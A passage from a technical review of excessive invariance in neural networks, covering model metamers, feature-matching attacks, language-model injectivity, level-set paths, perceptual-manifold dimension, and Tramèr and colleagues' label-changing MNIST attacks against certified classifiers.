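The network had not encountered such images before. In natural data, the logits and the nuisance variables indicate the same class, but metameric sampling combines logits and nuisance variables that indicate different classes. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that metamers would follow the natural distribution only if the two parts were statistically independent, which they are not when both encode the digit. The result therefore concerns unusual inputs and is compatible with high accuracy on ordinary ones. Jacobsen and colleagues also relied on readers to see that the class had changed, and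 reported no test with human labellers.

To check that invertible networks were not a special case, they attacked an ordinary ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. That network can't be run backwards, so they used gradient descent to adjust one image's pixels until its 1,000 logits approximately matched another's, taking 3,000 steps with no limit on the size of the change. The ResNet failed in the same way. But this attack matches features at the logits, so it has the same ambiguity as Sabour and colleagues' attack, and the invertible network remains better evidence for invariance.

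### Adversarially trained networks are harder to match

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that training a network against tiny changes makes feature matching harder, as expected if matching depends on sensitivity to such changes. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained against L2 perturbations of size 3, mainly on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. Under attacks of that size, the robust network was 81.9% accurate and the ordinary one 4.7%.

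For each network, they took a source image and a target image and changed the source to bring its features in the penultimate layer, the last before the logits, as close as possible to the target's. The result still looked like the source with the ordinary network but resembled the target with the robust one. The robust network produced this resemblance even when the search started from random noise or the target belonged to a class the network had never been trained on.

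Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much the source image could change. The ordinary network's features came close to the target's after a small change, but the robust network's features came close only when the limit was far larger than the training radius.

This looks like evidence against excessive invariance, and for the penultimate layer it is good evidence, although a failed search can't prove that no match exists. But the final prediction has a much larger pre-image. The logits are a linear function of the features, W·R(x) + b, where R(x) is a list of 2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50. With nine classes, there are at least 2,048 − 9 = 2,039 independent directions in which the features can change without altering any logit. The predicted class leaves still more freedom, because the logits can change as long as the largest one stays the largest. (Whether real pictures can produce all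 of these changes is another matter.)

When a twenty-pixel edit turns the handwritten 3 into a 5, a robust network's features might shift much of the way towards those of a typical 5. The edited digit would then not match the original in Engstrom and colleagues' test, but the network could still classify it as a 3, which would be an invariance error in the final prediction.

Adversarial training even encourages this combination, because it rewards a constant answer inside the norm ball but does not require constant features. So it can remove the match between the internal representations of a car and a distant dog and still leave the network misclassifying a nearby 5.

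### Model metamers tested on people

Engstrom and colleagues, like Jacobsen and colleagues, judged their images by eye. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues asked people to judge theirs. They made each image, called a metamer, by starting from white noise, to avoid steering the result towards any particular class, and adjusting it until its activations at a chosen stage of a network matched those of a natural image. They kept a metamer only if the match was much closer than between random pairs of natural images and the network gave it the same class as the original.

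Participants then saw each picture briefly and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Feather and colleagues tested ten standard vision networks, five of them trained on larger datasets than ImageNet. People recognised metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the originals. People's accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, while the networks recognised the metamers as easily as natural images. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. So did speech networks, whose late metamers sounded like noise to listeners trying to identify a word.

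Most of these metamers are not invariance adversarial examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. Many looked like noise, and for the late stages Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in which categories people chose. An oracle would label such pictures ⊥, not a different class. The metamers show that the networks disregard nearly everything people use to recognise an object, but Jacobsen and colleagues' metamers are better evidence that one recognisable class can replace another.

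Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable, which supports Engstrom and colleagues' finding, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. But for every network tested, people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers; the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

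One modified version of AlexNet had filters to reduce distortion when the network shrinks its internal images, and another had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. The two were about equally robust to ordinary adversarial perturbations and to feature matching, but people found the first network's metamers much easier to recognise. Resistance to feature matching is therefore a poor measure of whether a network shares human invariances.

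Feather and colleagues explain this with two sets of pictures, those that people cannot distinguish from the original and those that the network cannot. The network is robust if it gives every picture in the first set the original's class. Its metamers are recognisable if people give every picture in the second set the original's class. A network can meet either condition without meeting the other.

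Much of the invariance seems to be specific to each network and not required for recognising objects. Other networks, like people, mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, and changes to training or architecture reduced the problem. Still, any system that recognises objects, people included, might have strange metamers. This is hard to rule out because nobody can generate metamers for a human brain in this way.

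### Do language models keep everything?

Research on language models seems at first to conflict with this. A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position. It predicts the next token from the last position's final hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, different prompts almost surely give different final hidden states. A function with this property is called injective, and the pre-image of each prompt's final hidden state contains only that prompt.

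For two given prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function h of the model's weights. If the model consists of sufficiently smooth (real-analytic) operations, h is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which h is not zero. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of being in that set, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. Since the vocabulary and the prompt length are limited, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them together.

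They also looked for collisions in trained models, counting two prompts as a collision if their hidden states were less than 0.000001 apart. About 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts produced none. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, again with no collision.

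Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the input text from its hidden states. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed state, then does the same for the second, and so on. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. However, it requires the hidden states at every position, not just the last one.

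von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision, or when he rounded the hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few. (Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they had rounded the weights instead of the hidden states.) The hardest prompts to separate also moved closer together as prompts became longer. And von Strauss points out that his version of the guarantee does not cover common training practices such as clipping gradients or computing updates at low precision.

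A language model can still be too invariant in its answers, even if every prompt produces a different hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 16 billion possible two-token prompts, and an average of about 128,000 of them must share each predicted token. Many of these shared predictions are correct, because different prompts often have the same best continuation, but knowing that the model is injective doesn't help identify the cases where the answer should have changed.

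Jacobsen and colleagues' network clearly shows that a classifier can keep information without using it. The network was injective by design, so one could recover every pixel from its outputs, yet its logits stayed exactly the same while one digit turned into another. A language model may likewise have different hidden states for a question and its negation and still give both the same answer.

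## How large the region with one prediction is

Metamers and feature-matched images are individual collisions, but every input lies in a region of inputs that get the same prediction. Researchers can calculate how far such a region extends for a simple artificial task. For image networks, they have traced paths through the region and estimated its dimension, but these results are harder to interpret than they seem.

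### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two-spheres task that Jacobsen and colleagues used for their classifier with ten ignored coordinates. The spheres again have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one. A classifier can therefore separate the spheres perfectly by computing this sum and using any threshold between the two values.

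Gilmer and colleagues also considered a classifier that adds up the squares of only some coordinates. Suppose it uses 200 of the 500. A random point's squared length is spread fairly evenly over its coordinates, so the sum is about 200/500 = 0.40 for inner points and 0.40 × 1.69 = 0.68 for outer points. The standard deviations are about 0.03 and 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 misclassifies only about one point in 2,000, although the classifier ignores 60% of the input.

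The 300 coordinates the classifier ignores can take any values without changing its answer. For example, an inner point might have squared coordinates that add up to 0.40 over the coordinates the classifier uses and 0.60 over those it ignores. Multiplying every ignored coordinate by about 1.47 raises the second sum to 1.29 and the total to 1.69, which puts the point on the outer sphere. The classifier still computes 0.40 and answers "inner". The point has moved by 0.36, not much more than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres.

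Random test points would almost never reveal this error. The used coordinates account for about 40% of a typical outer point's squared length, but only 24% of the moved point's. Fewer than one random outer point in ten million has such a low share.

In higher dimensions a classifier can ignore even more. For 2,000 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues calculated an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴ for a classifier that ignores 62% of the coordinates. They also trained a network that could use at most 1,000 of the 2,000 independent directions. Its estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. A more conventional network, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million random test points. But they found a flat slice through the space in which this network labelled every point of the outer sphere "inner".

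Jacobsen and colleagues trained one of their invertible networks on points from two spheres, of radius 1 and 10, in 100 dimensions. It classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. They used metameric sampling to find a plane in which any point on the inner sphere could be moved to the outer sphere without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the nuisance variables, did not fail in this plane.

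### From a goose to a terrier

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) looked for similar paths between photographs. A level set contains all the inputs to which a classifier gives the same confidence for a class. For images with d pixel values, it normally has d − 1 dimensions, because to a first approximation only movement along the gradient changes the confidence. The paper's algorithm, Level Set Traversal, moves mostly at right angles to the gradient, whereas ordinary attacks move along it.

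To get from a photograph of a goose to one of a Scottish terrier, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute the difference between the terrier and the current image.
2. Remove the part of this difference that lies along the gradient of the loss for "goose".
3. Move by 1% of what remains.
4. Change each pixel by at most 0.002 to raise the confidence in "goose" again.

The method stops early if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value. With a standard ResNet-50, 400 steps produced an image that looks just like the terrier, and the network remained highly confident in "goose" throughout. The method worked on arbitrary pairs of ImageNet classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues also checked the straight lines from the original images to the final ones and found an average confidence of 96% along them. They describe the region as star-like, with arms reaching from the goose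 towards images of other classes.

The final images have the same ambiguity as feature-matched ones. They differ from the target photographs by a root-mean-square of 0.008 (about 2/255), and the largest change to any pixel value averages 0.046 (about 12/255), so the final image is also an ordinary adversarial example of the terrier. Confidence in "goose" drops rapidly along the straight line just past the final image.

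The path from the goose to the terrier is more informative than its endpoint. Balasubramanian and colleagues also drew straight lines from ordinary targeted adversarial examples to real images of the class that the network now predicted, and confidence in that class fell almost to zero along the way. On the path from goose to terrier, confidence in the goose class stays high, even where the terrier has become clearly visible. Images on that part of the path are invariance errors relative to the goose if people would label them as dogs. But many of the intermediate images are close to blends of two photographs, which people might find hard to label, and the study did not ask anyone to label them. The terrier is also far outside any norm ball commonly used around the goose.

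It is also unclear how much of this connectedness comes from training. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues found that paths generally connect images with similar predictions, and that in trained networks these paths are nearly straight (*Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). They conjecture that the connections are a geometric effect of high dimensions and exist even in untrained networks. If so, a path from an image of a goose to an image of a terrier would not show that the network had learned to ignore the difference between them.

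To see how wide the region is, Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence across triangles with the original image at one corner and two final images at the others. The average was 56% for the standard ResNet-50 and 83% for an adversarially trained one, and they concluded that adversarial training makes the network less sensitive far beyond its training radius. The comparison is not quite fair, because the robust network's final images stayed further from their targets, where confidence tends to be higher. But when the researchers stopped the standard network's paths after 200 steps, which left its images even further from the targets by root-mean-square distance, its average was still only 70%, so distance explains only part of the gap. For DeiT-S, a different type of network, the averages were 68% with standard training and 59% with adversarial training, so the effect may depend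 on the architecture.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure the whole region in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's **perceptual manifold** for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, keeping pixel values in that range, and stop once the probability passes 0.9.

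From up to a million such samples, they estimate the dimension with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their principal axes, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one axis, and equals the number of axes if they all have the same variance. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/18 = 2.

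For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Here the perceptual manifold consists of pictures with a similarity of at least 0.6 to the text. This is strict, since real photographs score only about 0.3 against a simple description. For "a photo of a bedroom" the participation ratio was above 135,000. A string of random letters gave about the same result, and the samples for both looked like noise.

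Salvatore and colleagues propose that the size of these regions explains ordinary adversarial examples. If the region for "cat" nearly fills the space, every picture of a dog must be close to it. They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional regions, and found this correlation across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The regions of the more robust networks were also further from random noise. Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250. For one of these networks, with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for the classes with the lowest ratios, such as deer at 80, included some recognisable pictures. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, and its samples were unrecognisable.

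### Does a high dimension mean too much invariance?

Most of these samples, like Feather and colleagues' noisy metamers, show none of the classes, so they are not invariance adversarial examples at any radius under Tramèr and colleagues' definition. They do reveal a different fault, overconfidence. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to choose one of its ten classes even for noise, but it could do so with less than 90% confidence.

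The sampling method also affects the dimension estimate. A small change to noise is enough to make a standard network confident, so the samples remain almost pure noise. A million samples of D independent values with equal variance have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/1,000,000), which is 3,063 for D = 3,072. The measured 3,060 is almost exactly what pure noise would give. This is good evidence that confident regions lie close to random noise, but it does not describe the rest of those regions.

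Stopping the search at a confidence threshold may also explain some of the correlation with robustness. Robust networks react less to small changes, so the search has to alter the noise more before it stops, and the resulting samples look less like noise. Robust networks are also less confident in general. Salvatore and colleagues put the networks' typical confidence at 60–70% on photographs they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold is harder to reach.

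*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with two of the same authors, started from training images instead of noise. It took random flat slices through the images and searched each slice for an input that the network would assign to a chosen other class. In a D-dimensional space, a random flat slice usually meets another flat region if their dimensions add up to at least D, and a similar rule holds for curved regions. On CIFAR-10, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were typically enough to reach a probability of 50% for that class, which puts the effective dimension of every class above 3,000.

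So starting from noise does not fully explain why standard networks have high-dimensional regions. But Fort and colleagues found that more accurate networks, and those more robust to corrupted data, had higher-dimensional regions. This does not directly contradict the later correlation, because the two studies measured dimension differently and tested different kinds of robustness. Still, the finding means that a lower dimension is not always a sign of a better network.

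Dimension doesn't measure size. Shrinking all the samples towards their average by a factor of a thousand would not change their participation ratio. In the ordinary geometric sense, every perceptual manifold has as many dimensions as the input space, because if a network is more than 90% confident about an input and its confidence varies continuously, the same is true throughout some small ball around that input.

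The set of pictures that people would call a cat also has all 3,072 dimensions, because anyone who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after a tiny change to any of the pixels. The CIFAR-10 photographs of cats, with their participation ratio of about 10, are only a small part of that set. Comparing these photographs with everything a network would confidently call a cat therefore exaggerates the difference between networks and people, although the noise images show a real difference.

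In the two-spheres task, a perfect classifier's region for "inner" is a ball that stops between the spheres. The classifier that uses only 200 of the 500 coordinates has an "inner" region that extends without limit in the other 300 directions and passes through the outer sphere. Both regions have 500 dimensions, but only the second classifier makes errors. Finding invariance errors therefore requires knowing where the true class changes and checking whether the prediction changes there too.

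## Changing the true label inside a norm ball

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance errors close to real pictures by making small changes to MNIST digits, asking people what the altered digits showed, and then running classifiers on them. At the usual L-infinity radius of 0.3, they changed roughly a fifth of the digits into different ones. At 0.4, one researcher, editing by hand, changed 88% of the digits into different ones, and a classifier with a mathematical guarantee at that radius almost always kept its old answer.

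Most of the method comes from the same five people's 2019 workshop paper (Jacobsen et al.). The 2020 paper added the radius of 0.4, the hand-edited digits and the test of a certified classifier.

### An attack that does not use the classifier

Unlike PGD, this attack looks for a small change that would make people read a different digit, and it uses no information about any classifier.

The attack can ignore the classifier because robust classifiers are meant to give the same answer throughout the norm ball, even on a picture of another digit. One has to run an ordinary robust network on such a picture to confirm that its answer stays the same, but a certified network is guaranteed to keep its answer and therefore misclassifies the picture.

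Another advantage is that people need to label the altered digits only once, and researchers can then test any number of classifiers on them. Rauter and colleagues, who used the attack to make training data, point out that its examples, unlike PGD examples, don't have to be regenerated whenever the network's weights change.

The disadvantage is that the attack does not search for the changes a particular network ignores. A network might correctly change its answer on all of these digits and still ignore some other change that matters to people. Doing well on them is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier has no invariance errors, although doing badly is strong evidence that it has some.

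### Changing a few pixels

The L0 version of the attack, described by Jacobsen and colleagues, finds a training digit of another class that closely matches the original, then copies into the original only the differences needed to change its true label.

1. Take the training digits whose label differs from the original's, after filtering out the 20% that are least typical.
2. Make transformed copies of them, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared (slanted) by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%.
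3. Choose the copy that is closest to the original in L0.
4. Mark each pixel where this copy and the original differ by more than 0.5.
5. Group the marked pixels into clusters. (The method, spectral clustering, groups points according to how closely they are connected.)
6. Apply every possible combination of these clusters to the original, which gives a set of candidate pictures.
7. Score the candidates with a generative model and use the scores to choose one.

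The transformations are needed because two handwritten digits rarely line up. A 3 and an 8 may share most of their shape, but if one is a few pixels to the left of the other, their strokes will differ in nearly every pixel. Moving or tilting the 3 removes these accidental differences, and it should still look like a 3. Jacobsen and colleagues assumed that such transformations rarely change the label, and had human labellers check the results.

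The paper illustrates the later steps with an 8 whose nearest neighbour is a 3. After alignment, the pixels that differ form three clusters, and only one matters for telling the two digits apart. The clusters can be combined in 2³ = 8 ways, including the combination that changes nothing, and each combination gives a candidate image. One candidate fails to turn the 8 into a 3. Another succeeds but adds unnecessary pixels at the bottom. The best candidate changes only the cluster that matters.

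Asking people what they see in each candidate would take a lot of work, so Jacobsen and colleagues used the generative model to choose among them. This network is trained to produce digits of a requested class, and it can estimate how likely a picture is as an example of that class. Selecting candidates this way halved the number of changed pixels on average.

Across 1,000 test digits, the attack changed a median of 25 pixels and a mean of 25.9, or about 3% of the image. It took several minutes per digit, mostly for alignment, but Jacobsen and colleagues had not tried to speed it up.

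### Changing every pixel a little

The L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so this version doesn't have to decide which pixels to change. It again looks for a well-aligned training digit, but only among target classes that Jacobsen and colleagues had found to give convincing results. For example, they always paired a 1 with a 7 or a 4. The attack then moves every pixel of the original towards the target digit, as far as the limit allows. If x is the original's value at some pixel and t is the target's, the new value is

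x + (t − x), if t and x differ by at most ε; otherwise x + ε or x − ε, whichever is closer to t.

At ε = 0.3, a blank pixel where the target has ink goes from 0 to 0.3, and an inked pixel where the target is blank goes from 1 to 0.7. The result is the original digit with some of its strokes slightly faded and the target's missing strokes faintly drawn in. The faded strokes are still 0.4 brighter than the new ones. At ε = 0.4 the values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the difference is only 0.2. Raising the limit by a third therefore halves the contrast that helps people see the original digit. (At 0.5 the contrast would disappear, as in Mądry and colleagues' example of the uniform grey picture.)

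This procedure is crude because it treats all differing pixels alike, whether or not they affect how people read the digit. To see what a more careful attacker could do, Tramèr and colleagues built an image editor that enforces the L-infinity limit. One of the researchers used it to edit 50 randomly chosen test digits until each seemed to show something else.

### How often people saw a different digit

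Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered and half altered. Tramèr and colleagues report these success rates:

| Attack | Limit on the change | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| L0, automated | No fixed limit (median 25 pixels) | 55% |
| L-infinity, automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| L-infinity, by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| L-infinity, automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| L-infinity, by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

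The labellers were careful. All of them correctly labelled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% correctly labelled each of the other two. So when people gave an altered digit a new label, the alteration was almost certainly the reason.

Some of the success rates are probably higher than they should be under the rule that at least 70% of labellers must agree on the new label. Jacobsen and colleagues report in the text of their 2019 paper that 48 of the 100 L0 digits met this threshold for a new label, 34 met it for the original label, and 18 had no consensus. These counts cover all 100 digits, but the paper's table gives a success rate of 55%. Similarly, the table gives 21% for L-infinity at 0.3, although the text reports only 14 label changes.

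The higher figures probably count a label as changed whenever the most common answer differed from the original label, since Jacobsen and colleagues used that looser rule to choose which digits to test classifiers on. The 2020 paper applies the 70% threshold to the figure of 55 but keeps the other two counts, so the three add up to 107. The best estimates under the 70% threshold are therefore 48% for L0 and 14% for L-infinity at 0.3. The automated result at 0.4 may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

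The samples are also small. In the 2019 study, 40 people each judged 50 altered digits, which gave 2,000 judgments of 200 pictures, or about ten per picture. The 2020 study had the same number of labellers but more altered pictures, so each picture received fewer judgments. Chance could easily explain the difference between 21% and 26% at radius 0.3, but not the difference between 37% and 88% at radius 0.4, since a 95% confidence interval for 88% (44 out of 50) runs from about 76% to 94%.

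That large difference means the automated attack misses most of the label changes available at 0.4. So a failed attack on a digit is little evidence that its ball contains no image of a different digit, and all the success rates should be read as lower limits. In their conference slides, Tramèr and colleagues call better automated attacks an open problem.

The slides also put the highest possible "real" robust accuracy on MNIST at about 80% for radius 0.3 and about 10% for radius 0.4. These figures are roughly what is left after subtracting the digits whose true labels were changed. They limit how often a classifier can be right to give the same answer throughout the ball. According to the slides, the best certified accuracies at the time were 93% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, both above these limits.

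*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) uses the L0 result to check whether a defence is plausible. The defence was supposed to keep over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Since changing 25 pixels can be enough to change which digit people see, the paper calls such accuracy improbable for any defence. Its authors also suspected that an attack designed for this defence would break it.

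Their suspicion was reasonable, but a high score beyond the label-changing distance is possible. An implausibly high score may mean that the attacks were too weak or that the classifier is too invariant, and Tramèr and colleagues found a clear case of excessive invariance.

### A certified classifier that keeps the old label

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained MNIST classifiers with certificates at a radius of 0.4. For a test digit with label y, their method computes lower bounds, valid throughout the ball, on the logit for y minus each of the other nine logits. It certifies the digit if all nine bounds are positive.

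Training applies the usual cross-entropy loss to these bounds, which teaches the network to score y above the other classes even in the worst case. Interval bound propagation alone gives such loose bounds at the start that training often fails. Zhang and colleagues first combined it with a tighter method, then gradually switched to intervals alone as they raised the radius from zero to its final value.

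Their best network for radius 0.4 misclassified 2.76% of unaltered test digits and failed to certify 12.96%. Its certified accuracy was therefore 87%, meaning that no attack limited to 0.4 can push its accuracy on the original labels below that. A later version of the paper lowered the 12.96% to 12.06%, which matches the 88% in the slides.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the trained network on all 100 of their automated examples at radius 0.4, including those that had not changed the label people gave. The network gave the original label to 96% of them, close to its accuracy on unaltered digits, but its labels matched the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the digits edited by hand, its labels matched the human labels only 12% of the time.

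The attack almost entirely determines these agreement rates. People saw a new digit in 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so any classifier that always kept the original label would agree with them on 63% and 12%. A different network with the same guarantee would do about as badly, so the results do not mean that Zhang and colleagues' network is unusually weak.

### Why the proof is valid and the classifier still fails

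The certificate proves that the network answers y throughout the ball, but that answer is correct only where the true label is still y. The computation uses the network's weights, the original digit, its label and the radius, which are not enough to tell where the true label changes. For most of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand, the ball of radius 0.4 contains a picture of another digit.

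Jacobsen and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a classifier rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the digit. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to one of these values, so rounding hardly affects accuracy on ordinary digits. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.4. A pixel at 0 can rise only to 0.4, which rounds back to 0, and a pixel at 1 can fall only to 0.6, which rounds back to 1. If every pixel in the original image is 0 or 1, rounding therefore restores that image, and the classifier gives the same answer as before.

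This is a complete proof of robustness, and it requires no bounds on the network's layers. But the classifier is robust at 0.4 because light grey marks don't change its output. If an attacker adds pale grey strokes that turn a 1 into a 4, people will see the strokes, but the classifier will still output "1".

Zhang and colleagues describe the share of uncertified digits as a guaranteed upper bound on the test error under any L-infinity perturbation within the radius. This is true if "test error" means disagreement with the dataset's labels. But under that definition, a user can't learn from the guarantee how often the classifier will be right when someone alters its input. Zhang and colleagues wrote that robustness guarantees matter for uses such as autonomous driving and facial recognition, where users need that information.

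Combining the two results gives an estimate of how common the problem is. If 87% of test digits are certified and 88% have a picture of another digit in their ball, both must be true of at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of them. For each of these digits, an invariance adversarial example provably exists. Even if the 88% figure were really 76%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the overlap would still be at least 63%.

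The same network can classify 97% of unaltered digits correctly because real MNIST digits have strong black-and-white contrast. Two digits of different classes nearly always differ by almost 1 in at least one pixel, and a ball of radius 0.4 around a real 3 then doesn't overlap the ball around a real 5. The network can label everything in the first ball "3" and everything in the second "5" without making a mistake on the data. It makes its mistakes on faintly drawn digits, which are rare in MNIST.

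### How much depends on MNIST and on the radius

The most striking numbers come from a radius of 0.4 instead of the usual 0.3. Zhang and colleagues had presented their result at 0.4 as one of their main achievements and compared it with earlier certified results at the same radius, so Tramèr and colleagues can't be faulted for choosing an unreasonably large ball.

The larger radius, 0.4, can also affect classifiers that researchers test only at 0.3. In the later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues got their best certified accuracy at 0.3, about 93%, with a network trained at 0.4. That network had learned to keep the original label on many pictures that people would label differently, but the test at 0.3 left out any of those pictures that were more than 0.3 from the original.

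The objection is still partly right. At the standard radius of 0.3, the two attacks succeeded on 21% and 26% of digits, so most digits kept their true label under both. The assumption that small changes keep the label fails for a substantial minority of digits at 0.3 and for most of them at 0.4.

Having a single editor matters less than it might seem, because other people judged the results. The editor was an author of the paper and had a motive to succeed, but a picture that most of the judges read as a 5 is a counterexample no matter who drew it. A more skilled or patient editor could only have raised the success rate. It is less clear how much effort each edit took, or whether other editors would do as well. Rauter and colleagues note that the image-editing software is not public, although Tramèr and colleagues released ready-made examples and the code for the automated attacks.

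The choice of dataset is a more serious limit. Jacobsen and colleagues call MNIST a poor dataset for most work on adversarial examples, because its pixels are nearly binary and its classes well separated. They chose it because it was the only dataset on which researchers considered robustness to norm-bounded changes close to solved. They argued that if a constant answer throughout the ball were a good goal for any dataset, it would most likely be one for MNIST.

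This is a good reason to doubt that the goal is right in general, but it does not show how often the label changes inside the balls used for photographs, which have much smaller L-infinity radii. The automated attacks would help little in measuring this, because they depend on aligning two pictures so closely that they differ in only a few pixels. That is possible for a 3 and an 8 but hardly for photographs of a dog and a ship.

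## Why no single radius fits every input

Many more MNIST digits change their label within a radius of 0.4 than within 0.3, so choosing a smaller radius reduces the problem. But Tramèr and colleagues argue that robust training alone can't prevent both kinds of error at any radius. Researchers still normally use one radius for a whole dataset, as Salvatore and colleagues did in 2026 with 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

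### The label-changing distance

For an input x with true label y, the label-changing distance ε*(x) is the size of the smallest change that gives x a different class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

Only edits that turn a 3 into another digit, such as a 5, count when measuring ε*(x), which rules out turning it into static. The 3 that became a 5 after a twenty-pixel edit has an ε*(x) of at most 20 in L0, though someone might find a smaller edit. Every successful edit gives an upper limit on ε*(x), but a lower limit would require showing that all smaller changes keep the label.

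MNIST digits differ in how far they are from the nearest image with a different true label. Judging by edits made by hand, this L-infinity distance is at most 0.3 for about a quarter of the digits and probably between 0.3 and 0.4 for most of the others.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any other input. In symbols, whenever O(x) = O(x₁) = y and O(x₂) ≠ y,

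dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

**Distance-oracle misalignment** means that, for at least one input x, some x₂ with a different label is at least as close to x as some x₁ with the same label.

No norm can be aligned in this sense. Suppose someone turns a 3 into a 5 in a thousand tiny steps. At some step, most people stop seeing a 3. The last picture they still read as a 3 is one tiny step away from a picture they don't, but it is much further from the original 3. The same thing happens at the edge of any class. For robust training, the important question is whether the norm is also misaligned around the pictures in the dataset, most of which are not borderline cases.

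### Too small a radius and too large a radius

The argument concerns a single picture x with label y, and it has three premises.

1. Some picture x₁ of the same class is further from x than ε*(x).
2. Some picture x₂ of another class is exactly ε*(x) away from x.
3. A model that is robust at x with radius ε answers y throughout the ball of radius ε. The robust error around x puts no requirement on the model outside that ball.

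If ε is smaller than ε*(x), then x₁ is outside the ball, and the model may misclassify it. That would be a sensitivity error. If ε is larger than ε*(x), then x₂ is inside the ball, so the model must answer y and must be wrong. That is an invariance error. (Tramèr and colleagues group ε = ε*(x) with the smaller radii, but a ball of that radius already includes x₂. Nothing else in the argument depends on this.)

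Premise 2 is true by definition. Premise 1 doesn't quite follow from misalignment, because the definition allows x₁ and x₂ to be equally far from x and allows x₂ to be static, which ε*(x) excludes. But the premise is safe to assume for ordinary pictures, because it is easy to find a harmless change larger than a harmful one.

The argument against a radius above ε*(x) is stronger than the argument against one below it. Above ε*(x), any model that meets the requirement must make an error, so no perfect classifier can meet it. A model that meets the requirement at a smaller radius may still make an error, but a perfect classifier would meet it too. Chowdhury and Urner give a simple example with two equally common inputs that have different labels and are less than r apart. A perfect classifier fails the robustness test at radius r on both inputs. A classifier that gives both the same label passes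 on one of them, so it has the lowest possible robust error, although it is wrong half the time. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* notes that if the ball grows to include every possible input, the classifier that minimises this kind of risk gives every input the same label.

The argument therefore proves that low robust error doesn't guarantee correct answers at any radius, but not that reducing sensitivity errors always adds invariance errors, though the word "tradeoff" might suggest this. A cautious researcher could avoid forcing any errors by choosing a radius below the smallest ε*(x) in the dataset, but the model would then have no guaranteed protection against many larger changes that people would consider harmless.

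### Changes of the same size with different effects

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Consider two ways of changing one:

- Shift every value by 8/255. The L2 size is (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74.
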